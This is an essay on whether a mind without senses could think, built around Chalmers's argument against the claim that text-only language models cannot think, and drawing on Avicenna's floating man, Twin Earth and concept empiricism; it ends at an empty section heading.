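# Pure thinkers: can a mind without senses think, and what would that show about language models?

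## The argument that language models cannot think because they lack senses

A pure thinker is a hypothetical being that can think but has never had any senses. Philosophers have discussed beings of roughly this kind for centuries, mostly as angels and disembodied souls. Interest revived in the early 2020s because of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Many critics hold that a system built only from text cannot think, because nothing connects its words to anything it has seen or felt. Chalmers (2024) replied in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* that a pure thinker is possible, so a lack of senses does not by itself rule out thought. Whether that reply works depends largely on where thoughts get their meaning, which philosophers disagreed about long before language models existed.

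### What a text-only model is

A language model assigns probabilities to sequences of text, so it can predict how a text continues. Chalmers (2023), in the lecture slides *Can Large Language Models Think?*, gives the example "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy", after which a model gives the word "dog" a probability above 99%. To write a longer passage, the model adds a likely word, takes the lengthened text as its new input, and repeats.

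Large language models do this with an artificial neural network, a web of simple computing units joined by connections whose strengths are set by adjustable numbers. By early 2023, the largest models had more than 500 billion of these numbers. The numbers start out arbitrary, so the first predictions are worthless. Training then runs the network over billions of words, mostly from the internet, and hides what comes next at each point. After each prediction, it adjusts the numbers slightly so that the actual next word would have received a higher probability. An article in Communications of the ACM describes the usual next stage, in which people score the network's answers to sample questions, a second network learns to predict those scores, and further training makes the model more likely to give answers that people would rate highly.

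A text-only model is trained only on text and takes in and produces only text, so it never receives a picture or a sound. The people who wrote its training text could see and hear, and much of what they wrote is about what they saw and heard. A multimodal model also takes in images, sound or other data, and may control a robot body.

### Thoughts, concepts, content and reference

Chalmers counts both mental acts, such as judging and wondering, and standing states, such as believing and desiring, as thinking. His model case is judging, for instance that the sky is blue. Philosophers call this a propositional attitude because it is an attitude (judging) towards a proposition (that the sky is blue). One can also wonder whether the same proposition is true, or hope that it is. Such thoughts are made up of concepts, so judging that the sky is blue requires some concept of the sky and of blue.

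The content of a thought is how it represents the world, and it determines the conditions under which the thought is true. Reference is the relation between a word or concept and the thing it picks out. The two are easy to confuse, and *Word meaning in minds and machines* (Lake and Murphy, 2020; published in a psychology journal in 2023) uses the word "dog" to distinguish them. The word refers, roughly, to all the dogs there are. But dogs are born and die every day, and probably no dog alive thirty years ago is alive now, so if the word's meaning were simply that set of animals, it would mean something wholly different today than it did then. No speaker could hold every dog in her head either, but she can hold a concept, a body of knowledge about what dogs look like and how they behave, which lets her recognise one.

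On this account, words connect to concepts, and concepts connect to the world through perception and movement. Seeing a dog activates the concept of a dog, which may lead a person to say something or pat the dog. A text-only model has no such route from dogs to the word "dog", and the argument that it cannot think starts from this lack.

### The argument and the people behind it

Chalmers puts the argument in three lines:

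1. Language models lack sensory capacities.
2. Genuine thought requires sensory capacities.
3. So language models lack genuine thought.

If both premises are true, the conclusion follows. The argument draws on four works, although none states it in quite this form. Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, argued that the symbols in a computer have meaning only for the people who interpret them, unless the most basic symbols are grounded in the system's own sensory contact with things. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that a system trained only on linguistic form (the marks or sounds of a language, without what they stand for) cannot in principle learn meaning. Lake and Murphy claimed that word meanings must be grounded in perception and action, and that language models tie them far too closely to patterns in text. Browning and LeCun, in their 2022 essay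 *AI and the limits of language*, conceded that such models have some genuine understanding but called it shallow, because most human knowledge is not linguistic.

These claims differ in target as well as in strength. Harnad's target was the "symbolic" artificial intelligence of his day, in which a program manipulates tokens by explicit rules based only on their shape. He compared such a program to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. As *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out, he did not aim the problem at neural networks, and he thought it could be solved. In his own solution, neural networks ground symbols by picking out the features in sensory input that distinguish, say, horses from donkeys, and then attaching a name to whatever has those features. A text-only language model is also a neural network, but it gets no sensory input, so Harnad's exemption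 of neural networks helps it less than it may seem.

Harnad introduced the problem using the Chinese Room, John Searle's 1980 story of a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules for manipulating characters he cannot read. But Searle aimed the story at all computer programs, with or without cameras, so Chalmers sets it aside.

Bender and Koller were writing about language models. They define meaning as the relation between expressions and the communicative intents that speakers use them to convey, and they allow that an intent may concern an abstract world, such as a bank account or a computer's file system. On their account, a text-only model lacks access to something outside language, though this need not always be something one could see or touch. Lake and Murphy asked whether language models are good theories of how people represent word meanings. They were content for engineers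 to keep building useful systems without an answer.

Only the more severe of these critics come close to the three-line argument's conclusion that language models cannot think at all. Chalmers acknowledges that the critics' views vary, and describes their common core as the view that a language model's ability to think is "deeply limited if not absent altogether". Browning and LeCun, who hold only that the ability is deeply limited, could give up the premise that all thought requires senses without weakening their position much. The general form of the argument is still in circulation. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) teaches that text is ungrounded in the way that Harnad's symbols were.

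A defender of language models can answer this argument in three ways. The first is to deny that the models lack senses, because text comes in from outside and so counts as a kind of sensory input. A critic will reply that a keyboard is not a sense organ like an eye, and the two sides will then disagree about what a sense is. The second is to accept that language models have no senses but deny that thought requires any. Chalmers mainly takes this approach, which is why he needs pure thinkers. The third is to concede the argument for text-only models but point out that it does not apply to multimodal ones, which take in images and sound. Many critics could accept this answer, because it leaves their link between thought and the senses intact and treats the lack of senses as a problem that the right equipment can fix.

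### The sense-thought thesis

Philosophers have long disagreed over the premise that thought requires senses. Aristotle wrote that the soul never thinks without an image, Aquinas wrote that nothing is in the intellect that was not first in the senses, and Hume wrote that all our simple ideas first come from simple impressions. Plato, by contrast, held that we can think about the forms (for him, the eternal patterns of things) before we have a body, and Descartes held that the pure intellect thinks independently of the senses.

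Chalmers calls the premise the sense-thought thesis. The thesis is that, necessarily, if a being thinks at a time *t*, then it was able to sense at *t* or earlier. "Necessarily" makes the thesis apply to every possible thinker, so a single possible counterexample refutes it, even if no such being ever exists. "Able" means that the senses need not be in use, so a person asleep in a dark, silent room is not a counterexample, and neither is someone who thinks for an hour while noticing nothing.

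This formulation concerns past sensing. It fits Aquinas and Hume, who trace thoughts back to earlier sensing, and it allows that someone who loses every sense in an accident could go on thinking with the concepts they had already acquired. Aristotle's remark instead suggests that a thinker must have sensory or "quasi-sensory" capacities at the time of thinking. Quasi-sensory capacities are those, such as visual imagery, that usually derive from a sense but can outlast it.

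In 1966 the philosopher Peter Unger described the kind of case for which the two versions have different implications. Suppose that a being comes into existence as an exact internal duplicate of a person who has lost all her senses but still thinks. The duplicate has never been able to sense anything. The past-directed thesis implies that it cannot be thinking, which many people will find hard to accept because it is internally identical to someone who is. The present-directed thesis does not have this implication if the duplicate shares her imagery. Chalmers does not choose between the two theses. He stipulates that a pure thinker has neither past senses nor present imagery, so that it would be a counterexample to both.

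The thesis also varies in scope. Debate in the history of philosophy and in cognitive psychology has mainly been about whether it holds for human beings. The claim that it holds for all possible thinkers has had surprisingly few defenders. Aristotle and Aquinas accepted the thesis for humans but not for all thinkers, since they believed that angels and God think without being able to sense. The argument about language models needs a version of the thesis broad enough to include machines. Evidence that human thought always draws on the senses would not be enough, because a machine might think in some other way.

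The word "grounding" is also ambiguous. It can mean that sensing causes thought, as when a child acquires the concept of red by seeing red things. Or it can mean that sensing is part of what a thought is, so that having the concept of red consists partly in being able to see or picture red. Philosophers now usually mean the second, constitutive relation, while cognitive scientists sometimes mean one and sometimes the other. The first does not imply the second, since someone might need the senses to acquire a concept but not to keep or use it afterwards.

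Chalmers asks whether a being could think without ever having been able to sense. If such a being is possible, then sensing is neither a necessary cause nor a necessary part of thought, so he doesn't have to choose between the two. But this argument relies heavily on judgments about what is possible for beings that nobody has met. It also doesn't rule out the more modest claim that human thought in fact develops from the senses.

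### What counts as sensing

The argument is indefinite until "sense" is defined. Chalmers identifies three features in the ordinary notion. The senses supply input from the outside world. They involve a rich kind of experience, such as the look of a ripe tomato. They also involve analog or iconic representations, which vary with what they represent, as the height of the mercury in a thermometer varies with the temperature. Ordinary seeing has all three features, but visual imagery can lack input, unconscious perception can lack experience, and a digital sensor can lack analog representation.

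To test the sense-thought thesis, he counts a being as having senses if it has any one of input, sensory experience or analog representation. This broad definition makes the thesis harder to refute, because the thesis then demands less of a thinker. A being that lacks all three also lacks senses on every stricter definition, so if such a being can think, the thesis is false whichever of the three its defenders care about most. He also counts bodily senses, such as the feeling of where one's limbs are, and allows the thesis to be widened to cover movement for those who ground thought in action. He does not count introspection, the awareness of one's own thoughts, although he considers what would change if he did.

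Under the generous definition, language models have a sense because they receive input, so the premise that they lack senses is false. A critic can restore the premise by defining senses in terms of sensory experience or analog representation, which text-only models arguably lack. But the critic must then use "senses" the same way throughout the argument, and so must defend the claim that all thought requires sensory experience, or that all thought requires analog representation. Either claim is stronger than the one Chalmers set out to refute. The argument could still succeed, but a critic who relies on it has to name the feature of sensing that matters and explain why nothing could think without it.

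### Internalism, externalism and Twin Earth

One candidate for that feature is contact with the environment, and the case for it draws on a story by the American philosopher Hilary Putnam. In *The meaning of 'meaning'*, Putnam (1975) imagined Twin Earth, a planet almost exactly like ours. A clear liquid fills its lakes and falls as rain, and its English speakers call it "water". Water on Earth is H₂O, but the liquid on Twin Earth has a different, complicated chemical formula that Putnam abbreviates to XYZ.

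In 1750, a man on Earth called Oscar has a double on Twin Earth who is identical to him in appearance, feelings, thoughts and inner monologue. The lakes contain H₂O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth, but nobody on either planet knows enough chemistry to tell the two liquids apart. Oscar uses the word "water" to refer to H₂O, while his double uses it to refer to XYZ. If each is given a glass of XYZ and says "this is water", Oscar is mistaken and his double is right. Their heads match by hypothesis, so the difference comes from the liquid in their lakes.

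Putnam was attacking two assumptions that philosophers had commonly held together: that the meaning a speaker grasps depends only on the speaker's psychological state, and that meaning determines reference. The two Oscars share a psychological state but refer to different things, so the assumptions cannot both be true. Putnam gave up the first and concluded that "meanings ain't in the head".

Externalism is the view that content depends on the thinker's surroundings or history. Weak externalists believe this about some thoughts, and strong externalists believe it about all of them. Internalism is the view that at least one kind of content depends only on what is inside the thinker. An internalist can accept everything in Putnam's story and add that the Oscars also have something in common, since each is thinking of the clear, drinkable liquid around him. Internalism is therefore compatible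 with weak externalism, and many philosophers hold both views.

The difference between weak and strong externalism matters for the argument about language models. If strong externalism is true, a being cut off from its surroundings has no thoughts at all, and anyone who thinks the senses provide the necessary connection has a reason to accept the sense-thought thesis. Twin Earth alone does not establish strong externalism, because it concerns the name of a natural substance, and it is hard to construct a similar story for the number two. Chalmers therefore finds weak externalism very plausible and strong externalism much less so. Moreover, both Oscars can see. They differ in their surroundings, and the story does not rule out that some other connection to those surroundings, perhaps through other people's words, would do as well as eyesight.

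### The address and the limits of its conclusion

Chalmers gave his paper, then titled "Can a Large Language Model Think?", in Montreal on 6 January 2023 as the presidential address to the Eastern Division of the American Philosophical Association. On 24 March 2023, New York University's Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness held a public debate on the question *Do Language Models Need Sensory Grounding for Meaning and Understanding?* Chalmers's NYU colleagues Yann LeCun (who also worked for Meta), Brenden Lake and Jacob Browning argued "yes". Chalmers argued "no" with Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist at Brown University and Google, and Gary Lupyan, a psychologist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison.

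The published address is more cautious than its original title might suggest. Chalmers describes his case as a brisk overview that sets a challenge for opponents. He claims to have rebutted one argument that language models cannot think or understand, but he does not argue that they do. He grants that a being without senses would be limited in what it could think, and would probably never have a full concept of red. He offers no positive theory of what gives thoughts their content, although he finds the picture "congenial" to an account he defended earlier, on which most concepts get their content from their role in a thinker's reasoning.

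Chalmers went further in the slides, where he also considered the objections that text is too poor a source for meaning and that a system without a body lacks practical skill. He concluded that there is a prima facie case (one that stands unless defeated) that language models can think in principle. But he declined to argue that any model of the time did think, or that language models could be conscious.

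Chalmers's published argument leaves several other objections for separate treatment. Some philosophers hold that thought requires a living brain, or consciousness, and others have argued from Gödel's theorems in mathematical logic that no computer can match the human mind. Another objection is that language models have no communicative intent. Setting this last one aside matters most, because Bender and Koller define meaning in terms of communicative intent. If a pure thinker is possible, then a mind can think without senses, but that would not show that a system trained to predict text ever means anything by what it writes.

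## A mind without senses that thinks about arithmetic

### Avicenna's floating man

Around 1027 the Persian philosopher Avicenna (Ibn Sina) described a man who thinks without sensing anything, at the end of the first chapter of *On the Soul*, part of his encyclopaedic *Healing*. Avicenna asks the reader to imagine being this man, who comes into existence all at once, fully formed, and hovers in air or a void. His sight is blocked, the air doesn't press on his skin, and his limbs are spread so that they never touch. Avicenna is sure that the man would know and affirm that he existed, but would not affirm that he had hands or feet, a heart or a brain, or any length, width or depth.

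Aristotle had defined the soul by its relation to a living body, and Avicenna wanted to know what the soul itself is. Since the floating man affirms himself without affirming any body, Avicenna concluded that what the man affirms is distinct from the body. Scholars disagree about what this conclusion means. Adamson and Benevich (2018), in *The Thought Experimental Method*, read it as the claim that being related to a body is no more part of a soul's essence than having three equal sides is part of a triangle's. Kaukua (2020), in *The Flying and the Masked Man, One More Time*, reads it as the claim that the soul can exist independently of the body it governs.

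The usual objection is that Avicenna commits the "masked man" fallacy. In Kaukua's example, someone may know Darth Vader without knowing Anakin Skywalker, but it doesn't follow that they are two people. Likewise, the floating man might be a body without knowing it. Adamson and Benevich defend Avicenna by adding a premise from his theory of knowledge, that whoever grasps an essence can grasp everything that belongs to it. Kaukua answers that the man may well know that he exists without knowing what he is.

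For the question of whether thought requires senses, it matters only that the man thinks, whatever he is made of. Some medieval readers used the story this way. Cory (2012), in *The Footprint of Avicenna's Flying Man in the Early Aquinas*, describes how the Latin translation of Avicenna led theologians to treat self-knowledge as a psychological phenomenon that needed explaining. Many of them came to believe that the soul always knows itself, even when it is busy with other things. Matthew of Aquasparta, a theologian of the later thirteenth century, used the floating man to argue that self-consciousness does not require sensory knowledge.

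Aquinas disagreed. Early in his career he accepted that the soul always knows itself, but as Cory shows, he soon came to hold that the human intellect has no activity of its own until it has something else to know, and that it perceives itself only in knowing other things. He never mentions the floating man, but on his mature view a man with nothing to perceive would presumably have no act of thinking to be aware of. According to Kaukua, theologians of Avicenna's own time also held that nobody can be aware of himself without being somehow aware of his body, and undergraduates still raise this objection. Avicenna gives no argument against it in the passage itself, relying on readers who can see the truth without instruction.

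Even if the floating man thinks, he is not a pure thinker. His eyes work, although they have nothing to see, and his limbs would feel each other if they touched. He may also feel the position of his limbs or the inside of his body, and perhaps he can picture things. The story therefore suggests at most that someone can think without *using* any senses. In *Do Language Models Require Sensory Grounding for Meaning and Understanding?*, his slides for the New York University debate, Chalmers (2023) puts a question mark after the suggestion that the man thinks without sensory capacities. He mentions that one could strengthen the conclusion by arguing that thought cannot depend on capacities that are never used. That step is open to doubt, because if having the concept of red consists partly in being able to recognise red things, a person can have that ability in the dark.

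The man's sudden creation is more helpful. In *Conscious Thought Under Sensory Deprivation*, Almotahari compares him to a person the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe imagined in 1975, who floats in a tank of tepid water, anaesthetised and unable to see, and tells herself "I won't let this happen again!" She may have learned every concept she uses from a lifetime of sensing, but the floating man has no past. If he can think, a thinker need not have learned its concepts by sensing things.

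### Zoe, Sawyer's AI and Helen Keller

Zoe, a character in the philosopher Uriah Kriegel's 2015 book *The Varieties of Consciousness*, is closer to a pure thinker. She has no sensory experience, pleasure, pain or emotions, but she is a mathematical genius. Kriegel uses her to argue for cognitive phenomenology, the view that there is something it is like to think, beyond any sensations or images that accompany the thought. If Zoe is possible and her mathematical thinking is conscious, then some conscious experience is not sensory.

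Chalmers points out that Zoe falls short of a pure thinker because she had sensory experiences in the past and her brain still processes sensory information unconsciously. It is also disputed whether she is possible. Sacchi and Voltolini (2016) share Kriegel's conclusion, but in *Another Argument for Cognitive Phenomenology* they give a further argument that the story is metaphysically possible.

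Her case still bears on pure thinkers, because two common views about consciousness together imply the sense-thought thesis. If all thought requires consciousness, and all conscious experience is sensory, then all thought requires sensory experience and pure thinkers are impossible. Chalmers imagines pure thinkers as conscious beings who experience their own reasoning, and he is sympathetic to Kriegel's argument against the second view. He adds that even if Kriegel is wrong, pure thinkers could be possible as long as a being with no conscious experience can think. Anyone who rejects pure thinkers on these grounds needs an argument for each view.

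*The Cognitive Phenomenology Argument for Disembodied AI Consciousness* goes further than Kriegel. It starts from a strong version of the view that thinking has an experience of its own, and infers that consciousness does not require sensory processing. It concludes that a conscious AI, if one is possible, would not need a body. The case of Zoe alone would not support that inference, because Kriegel leaves her sensory processing in place.

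In Robert Sawyer's science-fiction novel *Wake*, an AI system without any senses gradually wakes up and starts to think. The system may have something like voices in its head, which would count as auditory imagery, so Chalmers suggests imagining the same system without them. If that system thinks, it is a pure thinker.

No actual human being is a pure thinker. Helen Keller, the deaf and blind American writer who is sometimes brought up as an example, could touch, smell and taste, and she could feel her own body. She also wasn't deaf and blind from birth. Chalmers knows of no human who has lacked every sense, including bodily senses, from the start of life, and he thinks such a person would very likely never develop the ability to think. Future technology might be able to switch on some of a person's thinking without the senses, although he notes that this would probably be cruel.

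Even if people without senses would never think, that wouldn't show that all thought needs the senses, though a critic could count it in favour of the sense-thought thesis. A human brain also needs oxygen to develop, and nobody concludes from this that every possible thinker must breathe.

### One plus one, and infinitely many primes

Chalmers begins with a system that has no inputs or outputs and thinks only about arithmetic. It judges that one plus one is two, and goes on to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers (whole numbers greater than one that can be divided evenly only by themselves and one).

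The proof, which goes back to Euclid, is short enough to show what the system would have to think. Multiplying all the primes in any finite list and adding one gives a number that leaves a remainder of one when divided by any prime on the list, so none of them divides it evenly. But every whole number greater than one has at least one prime factor. The result must therefore have a prime factor that is missing from the list, so no finite list contains all the primes. With the list 2, 3 and 5, the result is 31, which is prime. With the first six primes, the result is 30,031, which is the product of 59 and 509, two primes that are not on the list.

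To follow this proof, a thinker needs concepts such as *number*, *multiply*, *divide*, *every* and *not*. None of them is a concept of how something looks, sounds or feels. A human reader may well picture numerals in a row, but the row is not part of the proof, which would be just as good for someone who pictured nothing.

Arithmetic also avoids a complication in the floating man's thoughts about himself. To know that he is thinking, he presumably has to introspect, and some philosophers count introspection as an inner sense. If they are right, he is using a sense. A system can judge that one plus one is two without attending to its own thoughts.

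### From what is conceivable to what is possible

A story about a thinking machine in a novel does not prove that there could be one. Chalmers gets from the story to the possibility with an argument that has three premises:

1. At first sight, one can conceive of a being that thinks about arithmetic but has never had senses.
2. Whatever one can conceive at first sight is possible, unless something defeats it.
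3. Nothing defeats it.
4. So such a being is possible.

To support the first premise, Chalmers says that the idea of an AI system without senses, or of a disembodied mind, contains no obvious contradiction. This is a modest standard. The idea of a married bachelor fails it, because anyone who understands the words can see the contradiction.

The second premise allows for two kinds of defeater. The first kind shows that people never conceived what they thought they had. A beginner may suppose that there is a largest prime and notice nothing wrong until they learn from Euclid's proof that this leads to a contradiction. The second kind undermines only the inference from conceivability to possibility. People could once imagine water that contained no hydrogen, and in a sense they still can. But if water is H₂O, they are imagining a different liquid that resembles water, like the liquid on Putnam's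 Twin Earth. Philosophers say that something is conceivable *prima facie* if it passes a first inspection, and *secunda facie* if it still passes after a search for defeaters.

The third premise therefore needs the most defense. Chalmers considers several possible defeaters and says his arguments against them are quick and "far from conclusive".

### Hidden essences and schminking

The most important candidate compares thinking to water. Chemists discovered that everything people called water had the same underlying nature, and many philosophers conclude that nothing without this nature could be water. Perhaps thinking has an underlying nature too. Scientists might discover that every actual case of thinking, or at least every clear human case, involves a certain state T, and that T requires the capacity to sense. If thinking is T, then a being without senses cannot think, even if it convincingly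 seems to.

On this view, a system without senses that seems to prove theorems is doing what Chalmers calls "schminking" rather than thinking. Schminking meets every condition someone could find by reflecting on the concept of thinking, but it lacks T.

He replies first that the word "thinking" does not work like "water". If Martians turned out to reason, plan and argue by means of completely different internal processes, he would say that they think in a different way, not that they fail to think. Similarly, sundials and quartz watches have very little in common inside, but both are clocks because of what they do. His second reply is that it hardly matters if he is wrong about the word, because a being that schminks would be on a par with a being that thinks.

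The first reply depends on a judgment about how the word "thinking" works, which some people will accept more easily than others. Someone who believes that thought is a natural kind, like water or gold, will regard whether the Martians think as an open scientific question. The second reply doesn't depend on the word, but it assumes that schminking has everything people care about in thinking, including content. A schminker's state has to be *about* the number two in the way that a person's thought is. Harnad argued that ungrounded symbols are about nothing, except to the people who interpret them. If he is right, a system without senses is not even schminking, because being about something is one of the conditions that reflection on thinking reveals. The second reply therefore works against someone who grants that the system's states have content but refuses to call them thoughts, and fails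 to answer someone who denies that they have content.

Chalmers also says that cognitive science and philosophy currently offer no compelling candidate for T. He allows that someone might discover a deep hidden essence that ties at least human thought to the senses. The remaining defeaters are in effect proposals about what T could be.

### Are all concepts partly sensory?

Concept empiricism is the view that some concepts (the weak version) or all concepts (the strong version) are partly made of sensory experience or sensory representation. Nearly everyone accepts the weak version for *red*. Only the strong version would defeat the argument, because the arithmetical thinker needs only concepts such as *two* and *plus*.

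The eighteenth-century French philosophers Diderot and Condillac held that there is no cognition without sensation. More recently, the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou, in a 1999 paper on "perceptual symbol systems", and the philosopher Jesse Prinz, in *Furnishing the Mind*, argued that even abstract concepts, including mathematical ones, have a sensory basis, at least in humans.

An empiricist account of small numbers is easy to imagine. A child sees pairs of shoes, hears double knocks and holds up two fingers, and her concept of two might consist partly of traces of these experiences. Larger numbers are harder, since nobody can tell a picture of a thousand dots from a picture of a thousand and one. An empiricist can appeal to written numerals here, because "1000" and "1001" look different. But the numerals "7" and "VII" and the spoken word "seven" have no sensory features in common, yet a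 person can use all three to think of the same number. An empiricist may answer that the concept is a bundle of such images, but then something has to make them images of the same number. The obvious candidate is the way the person counts and calculates with them, which does not look or sound like anything.

Psychologists distinguish modal representations, which are in a format that belongs to a particular sense, as visual images are, from amodal representations, which are in a format that belongs to none. Chalmers, citing a 2023 review by Kaup and colleagues, describes the current consensus as being that both kinds play central roles in cognition, and that the evidence strongly favours amodal representation for abstract domains such as mathematics. He also says that concept empiricism, the view that all concepts have a sensory basis, has not won wide acceptance, and points to a critique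 of its methods by the philosopher Edouard Machery. A general problem with evidence for concept empiricism is that images can accompany a thought without being part of it. For example, someone who pictures two apples while adding one and one may not need the image to do the sum.

This evidence, if Chalmers describes it correctly, counts against the claim that human number concepts are *made of* sensory material. It leaves open whether people could have acquired them without sensing anything. Even if the concept of two is amodal, a human child might be able to form it only by seeing and touching pairs of things. A defender of the sense-thought thesis could therefore give up the claim about sensory formats and say instead that a thinker must have sensed things in the past. The floating man and Unger's duplicate are a better reply to this defender than any evidence about formats, because both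 are created suddenly, with no past sensing. An AI system whose builders installed its number concepts would be a similar case. The defender must say that these beings have no number concepts, even if they calculate exactly as a person does.

People who have been blind from birth can show that arithmetic does not require sight, but they cannot show that it requires no senses at all. Many of them learn mathematics, and if someone who has never seen anything understands *two* as well as a sighted person does, then the concept requires neither seeing pairs of things nor having visual images of them. But blind people hear two knocks and feel two fingers. They learn mathematics from speech or by touch, and they feel their own bodies move as they count. An empiricist who traces number to any of these experiences can accept every such result. If a study found the same brain activity in blind and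 sighted people during arithmetic, it would show that the activity doesn't depend on vision, but everyone in the study would still have several senses. Testing whether arithmetic requires any sense would take a person who has never had one, and there are no such people to study.

Even if strong concept empiricism were true of humans, it could be false of other thinkers. Barsalou himself allowed in a 2016 paper that AI systems might have amodal concepts. Earlier empiricists made similar exceptions. Besides Aristotle and Aquinas, Chalmers lists Berkeley, who exempted God, and Thomas Reid, who exempted souls or angels. These philosophers had religious reasons for believing in such thinkers, so their agreement is not much evidence that pure thinkers are possible, but it does show that they did not consider sensing part of the meaning of "thinking".

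Evidence about humans may still matter, however. Chemists examined only actual samples of water, but philosophers used their results to draw conclusions about every possible sample. If "thinking" works the same way, a discovery about human concepts might extend to Martians and machines. The relevance of the psychology of concepts thus depends on the earlier disagreement about hidden essences. As Chalmers presents the evidence, psychology does not provide the essence that the sense-thought thesis needs, because strong empiricism does worst with mathematics.

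### Tools, bodies and movement

Several other views would defeat the argument if they held for all thought. One is strong externalism, which ties every thought to the thinker's surroundings or history. Three more come from philosophers and cognitive scientists who think the mind extends beyond the brain.

According to the extended mind thesis, tools outside the head can be part of a person's thinking. For example, someone who works out a long multiplication on paper may be thinking partly with the paper. On the strong version of the thesis, all thinking consists partly of active connections to tools in the environment, which the thinker perceives and acts on, so a system without inputs or outputs could not think. Chalmers and the philosopher Andy Clark wrote the 1998 paper that made the extended mind thesis famous. They argued from parity that if an external process plays the same part as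 an internal process that counts as thinking, it should count as thinking too. That comparison depends on some thinking happening inside the head, so the argument cannot show that all thinking extends beyond it.

According to the strong embodied mind thesis, all thinking consists partly of processes involving the body. The strong enactive thesis is the same claim about motor action. Learning to count on one's fingers makes both theses tempting even for arithmetic. Chalmers cites recent reviews of the evidence by Khatin-Zadeh and colleagues and by Kaup and colleagues, and thinks they make the weak versions of these theses much more plausible than the strong ones. He grants that arithmetic may require a kind of *mental* action, since adding is something one does, but he finds it much less plausible that arithmetic requires the ability to move a body.

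Some enactivists will not recognise their view in this description, because they start from a theory of what a mind is rather than generalising from experiments on particular tasks. They hold that thinking is something a living creature does in dealing with its environment, and they approach arithmetic with that in mind. Evidence that people can add without moving would not trouble them much, because the people who add are still living creatures. They propose a hidden essence of thinking, and Chalmers's Martians bear on that proposal more directly than the psychological reviews do.

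Chalmers argues that the standard arguments for these views show only that *some* thought involves the senses, the environment, tools or the body, while ruling out a pure thinker would take a claim about *all* thought. He suspects the same is true of other possible objections to pure thinkers. An opponent could still combine the views and claim that every thought involves at least one of these things, even if no single one is involved in every thought. Refuting that claim would take a single thought that needs none of them, and the judgment that one plus one is two is about as good a candidate as there could be.

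### Does the argument assume that the system thinks?

We can imagine the arithmetical system in two ways. The first is as a machine that rearranges symbols by rules until it reaches a string that a mathematician would read as the end of Euclid's proof. Nobody doubts that such a machine is possible, but it doesn't follow that the machine thinks. The second is as a machine that *judges* that there are infinitely many primes. This would be a pure thinker, but a grounding theorist will say that no such machine can exist. The argument would be unfair if it depended on treating agreement that the first machine is possible as agreement that the second is.

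The historian Michael Marmura similarly objected that Avicenna's floating man begs the question, because it assumes that the man would be aware of himself. Adamson and Benevich reply that self-awareness is a premise of Avicenna's argument, and that his conclusion is about the soul. Chalmers can be defended in the same way. He asks readers to conceive of a being that thinks about arithmetic and lacks senses, and to check whether they find a contradiction. He does not derive the being's thinking from symbol manipulation. The being doesn't have to be a computer, since a disembodied mind of the kind Descartes believed in would refute the sense-thought thesis just as well.

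Still, a premise may appeal only to people who are already convinced. Kaukua thinks the floating man has this problem, because it persuades only readers already inclined to believe that people can know themselves immediately. Avicenna could fall back on separate arguments for that belief. Chalmers has less to fall back on, because he deliberately offers no theory of what gives a thought its content. If a grounding theorist asks why the system's symbol "2" means two when nothing outside connects it to pairs of things, the possibility argument gives no direct answer.

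If a system without senses uses "2" as the number after one, adds and multiplies with it correctly, and relies on it in proofs, it is hard to say what more it would need to mean two. Seeing a pair of shoes would not obviously add anything. This view goes beyond the possibility argument because it depends on the assumption that a concept can get its content from its role in reasoning. A critic could reply that the system's symbols only share a pattern with the numbers, as the beads on an abacus do, and that an abacus does not think about anything. The defender then has to explain how the system differs from an abacus. The system manipulates its own symbols and draws conclusions from the results, but whether this is enough depends on how content arises, which we cannot settle by imagining the case.

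The argument also establishes less than some people hope. A critic could accept that an angel could think about primes but hold that no machine could. She would have given up the sense-thought thesis without conceding anything about machines. To use the arithmetical case against her, a defender would have to show separately that being a machine makes no difference.

### Who has to prove what

The principle that conceivable things are possible by default puts the burden of proof on defenders of the sense-thought thesis, who must give a specific reason why a mind without senses could not think about arithmetic. They may object that the principle is too generous, because the absence of an obvious contradiction is, by itself, only slight evidence that something is possible. The idea of a largest prime is contradictory, for example, but the contradiction isn't obvious until one has seen the proof.

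What the floating man can show depends partly on Avicenna's view of God. Marmura accused Avicenna of an "unwarranted swerve from the hypothetical to the categorical", that is, of drawing conclusions about real souls from an imaginary one. Adamson and Benevich answer that God could create the floating man, which makes him possible as well as conceivable. They note that other medieval thought experiments appeal to divine power in the same way. Kaukua objects that for Avicenna the world follows necessarily from God's nature, so God could not have created anything different, and the floating man is conceivable but impossible. Avicenna could still use him to draw attention to the self-awareness that real people have, which is normally mixed in with everything else they notice. Chalmers needs more than conceivability, because he concludes that a pure thinker is possible.

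To undercut the argument about language models, Chalmers only needs to show that its premise, that thought requires senses, lacks support. His survey of defeaters goes a long way towards showing this, at least for readers who accept his account of the evidence. Critics who use the premise are making a claim about every possible mind, so it is reasonable to ask them for a reason. But Chalmers also says that the premise is false. To show that, he needs the first two steps of the possibility argument as well, and someone who finds a thinker without senses inconceivable, as Avicenna's theologians might have, will not accept the first step.

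### Is arithmetic a special case?

People can't see, hear or touch the number two, so a being without senses has as much contact with it as they do. But people have perceived trees and cities, and the pure thinker has not, so its success with arithmetic is weak evidence that it could think about them. Chalmers concedes that a conclusion about arithmetic alone "may not be a strong conclusion". He doesn't immediately extend it to all of mathematics, because geometry may rely on spatial thinking, and people's grasp of space may come partly from perceiving it.

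A critic can respond by claiming only that all thought *about the concrete world* requires senses. The arithmetical thinker is not a counterexample to this weaker thesis. But the weaker thesis supports only the conclusion that language models have no genuine thoughts about concrete things. They might still think about numbers, so the critic can no longer use the thesis to argue that they do not think at all.

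Some critics, including Browning and LeCun, would lose little by conceding that a mind without senses could think about arithmetic. Harnad would lose more, because if a system could think about primes using symbols that have never had any connection to the senses, then symbols don't always get their meaning from such a connection. He would need to explain why arithmetic is an exception or deny that the system is thinking about primes.

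## A thinker that has never been in contact with anything

Some externalists hold that nothing makes a sealed-off system's symbol "2" mean two, because content comes from a thinker's interactions with its surroundings or from its history. On their view, a being with neither has no thoughts, however orderly its inner workings. If they are right about every thought, Chalmers's arithmetical thinker calculates without thinking.

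### Unger's duplicate

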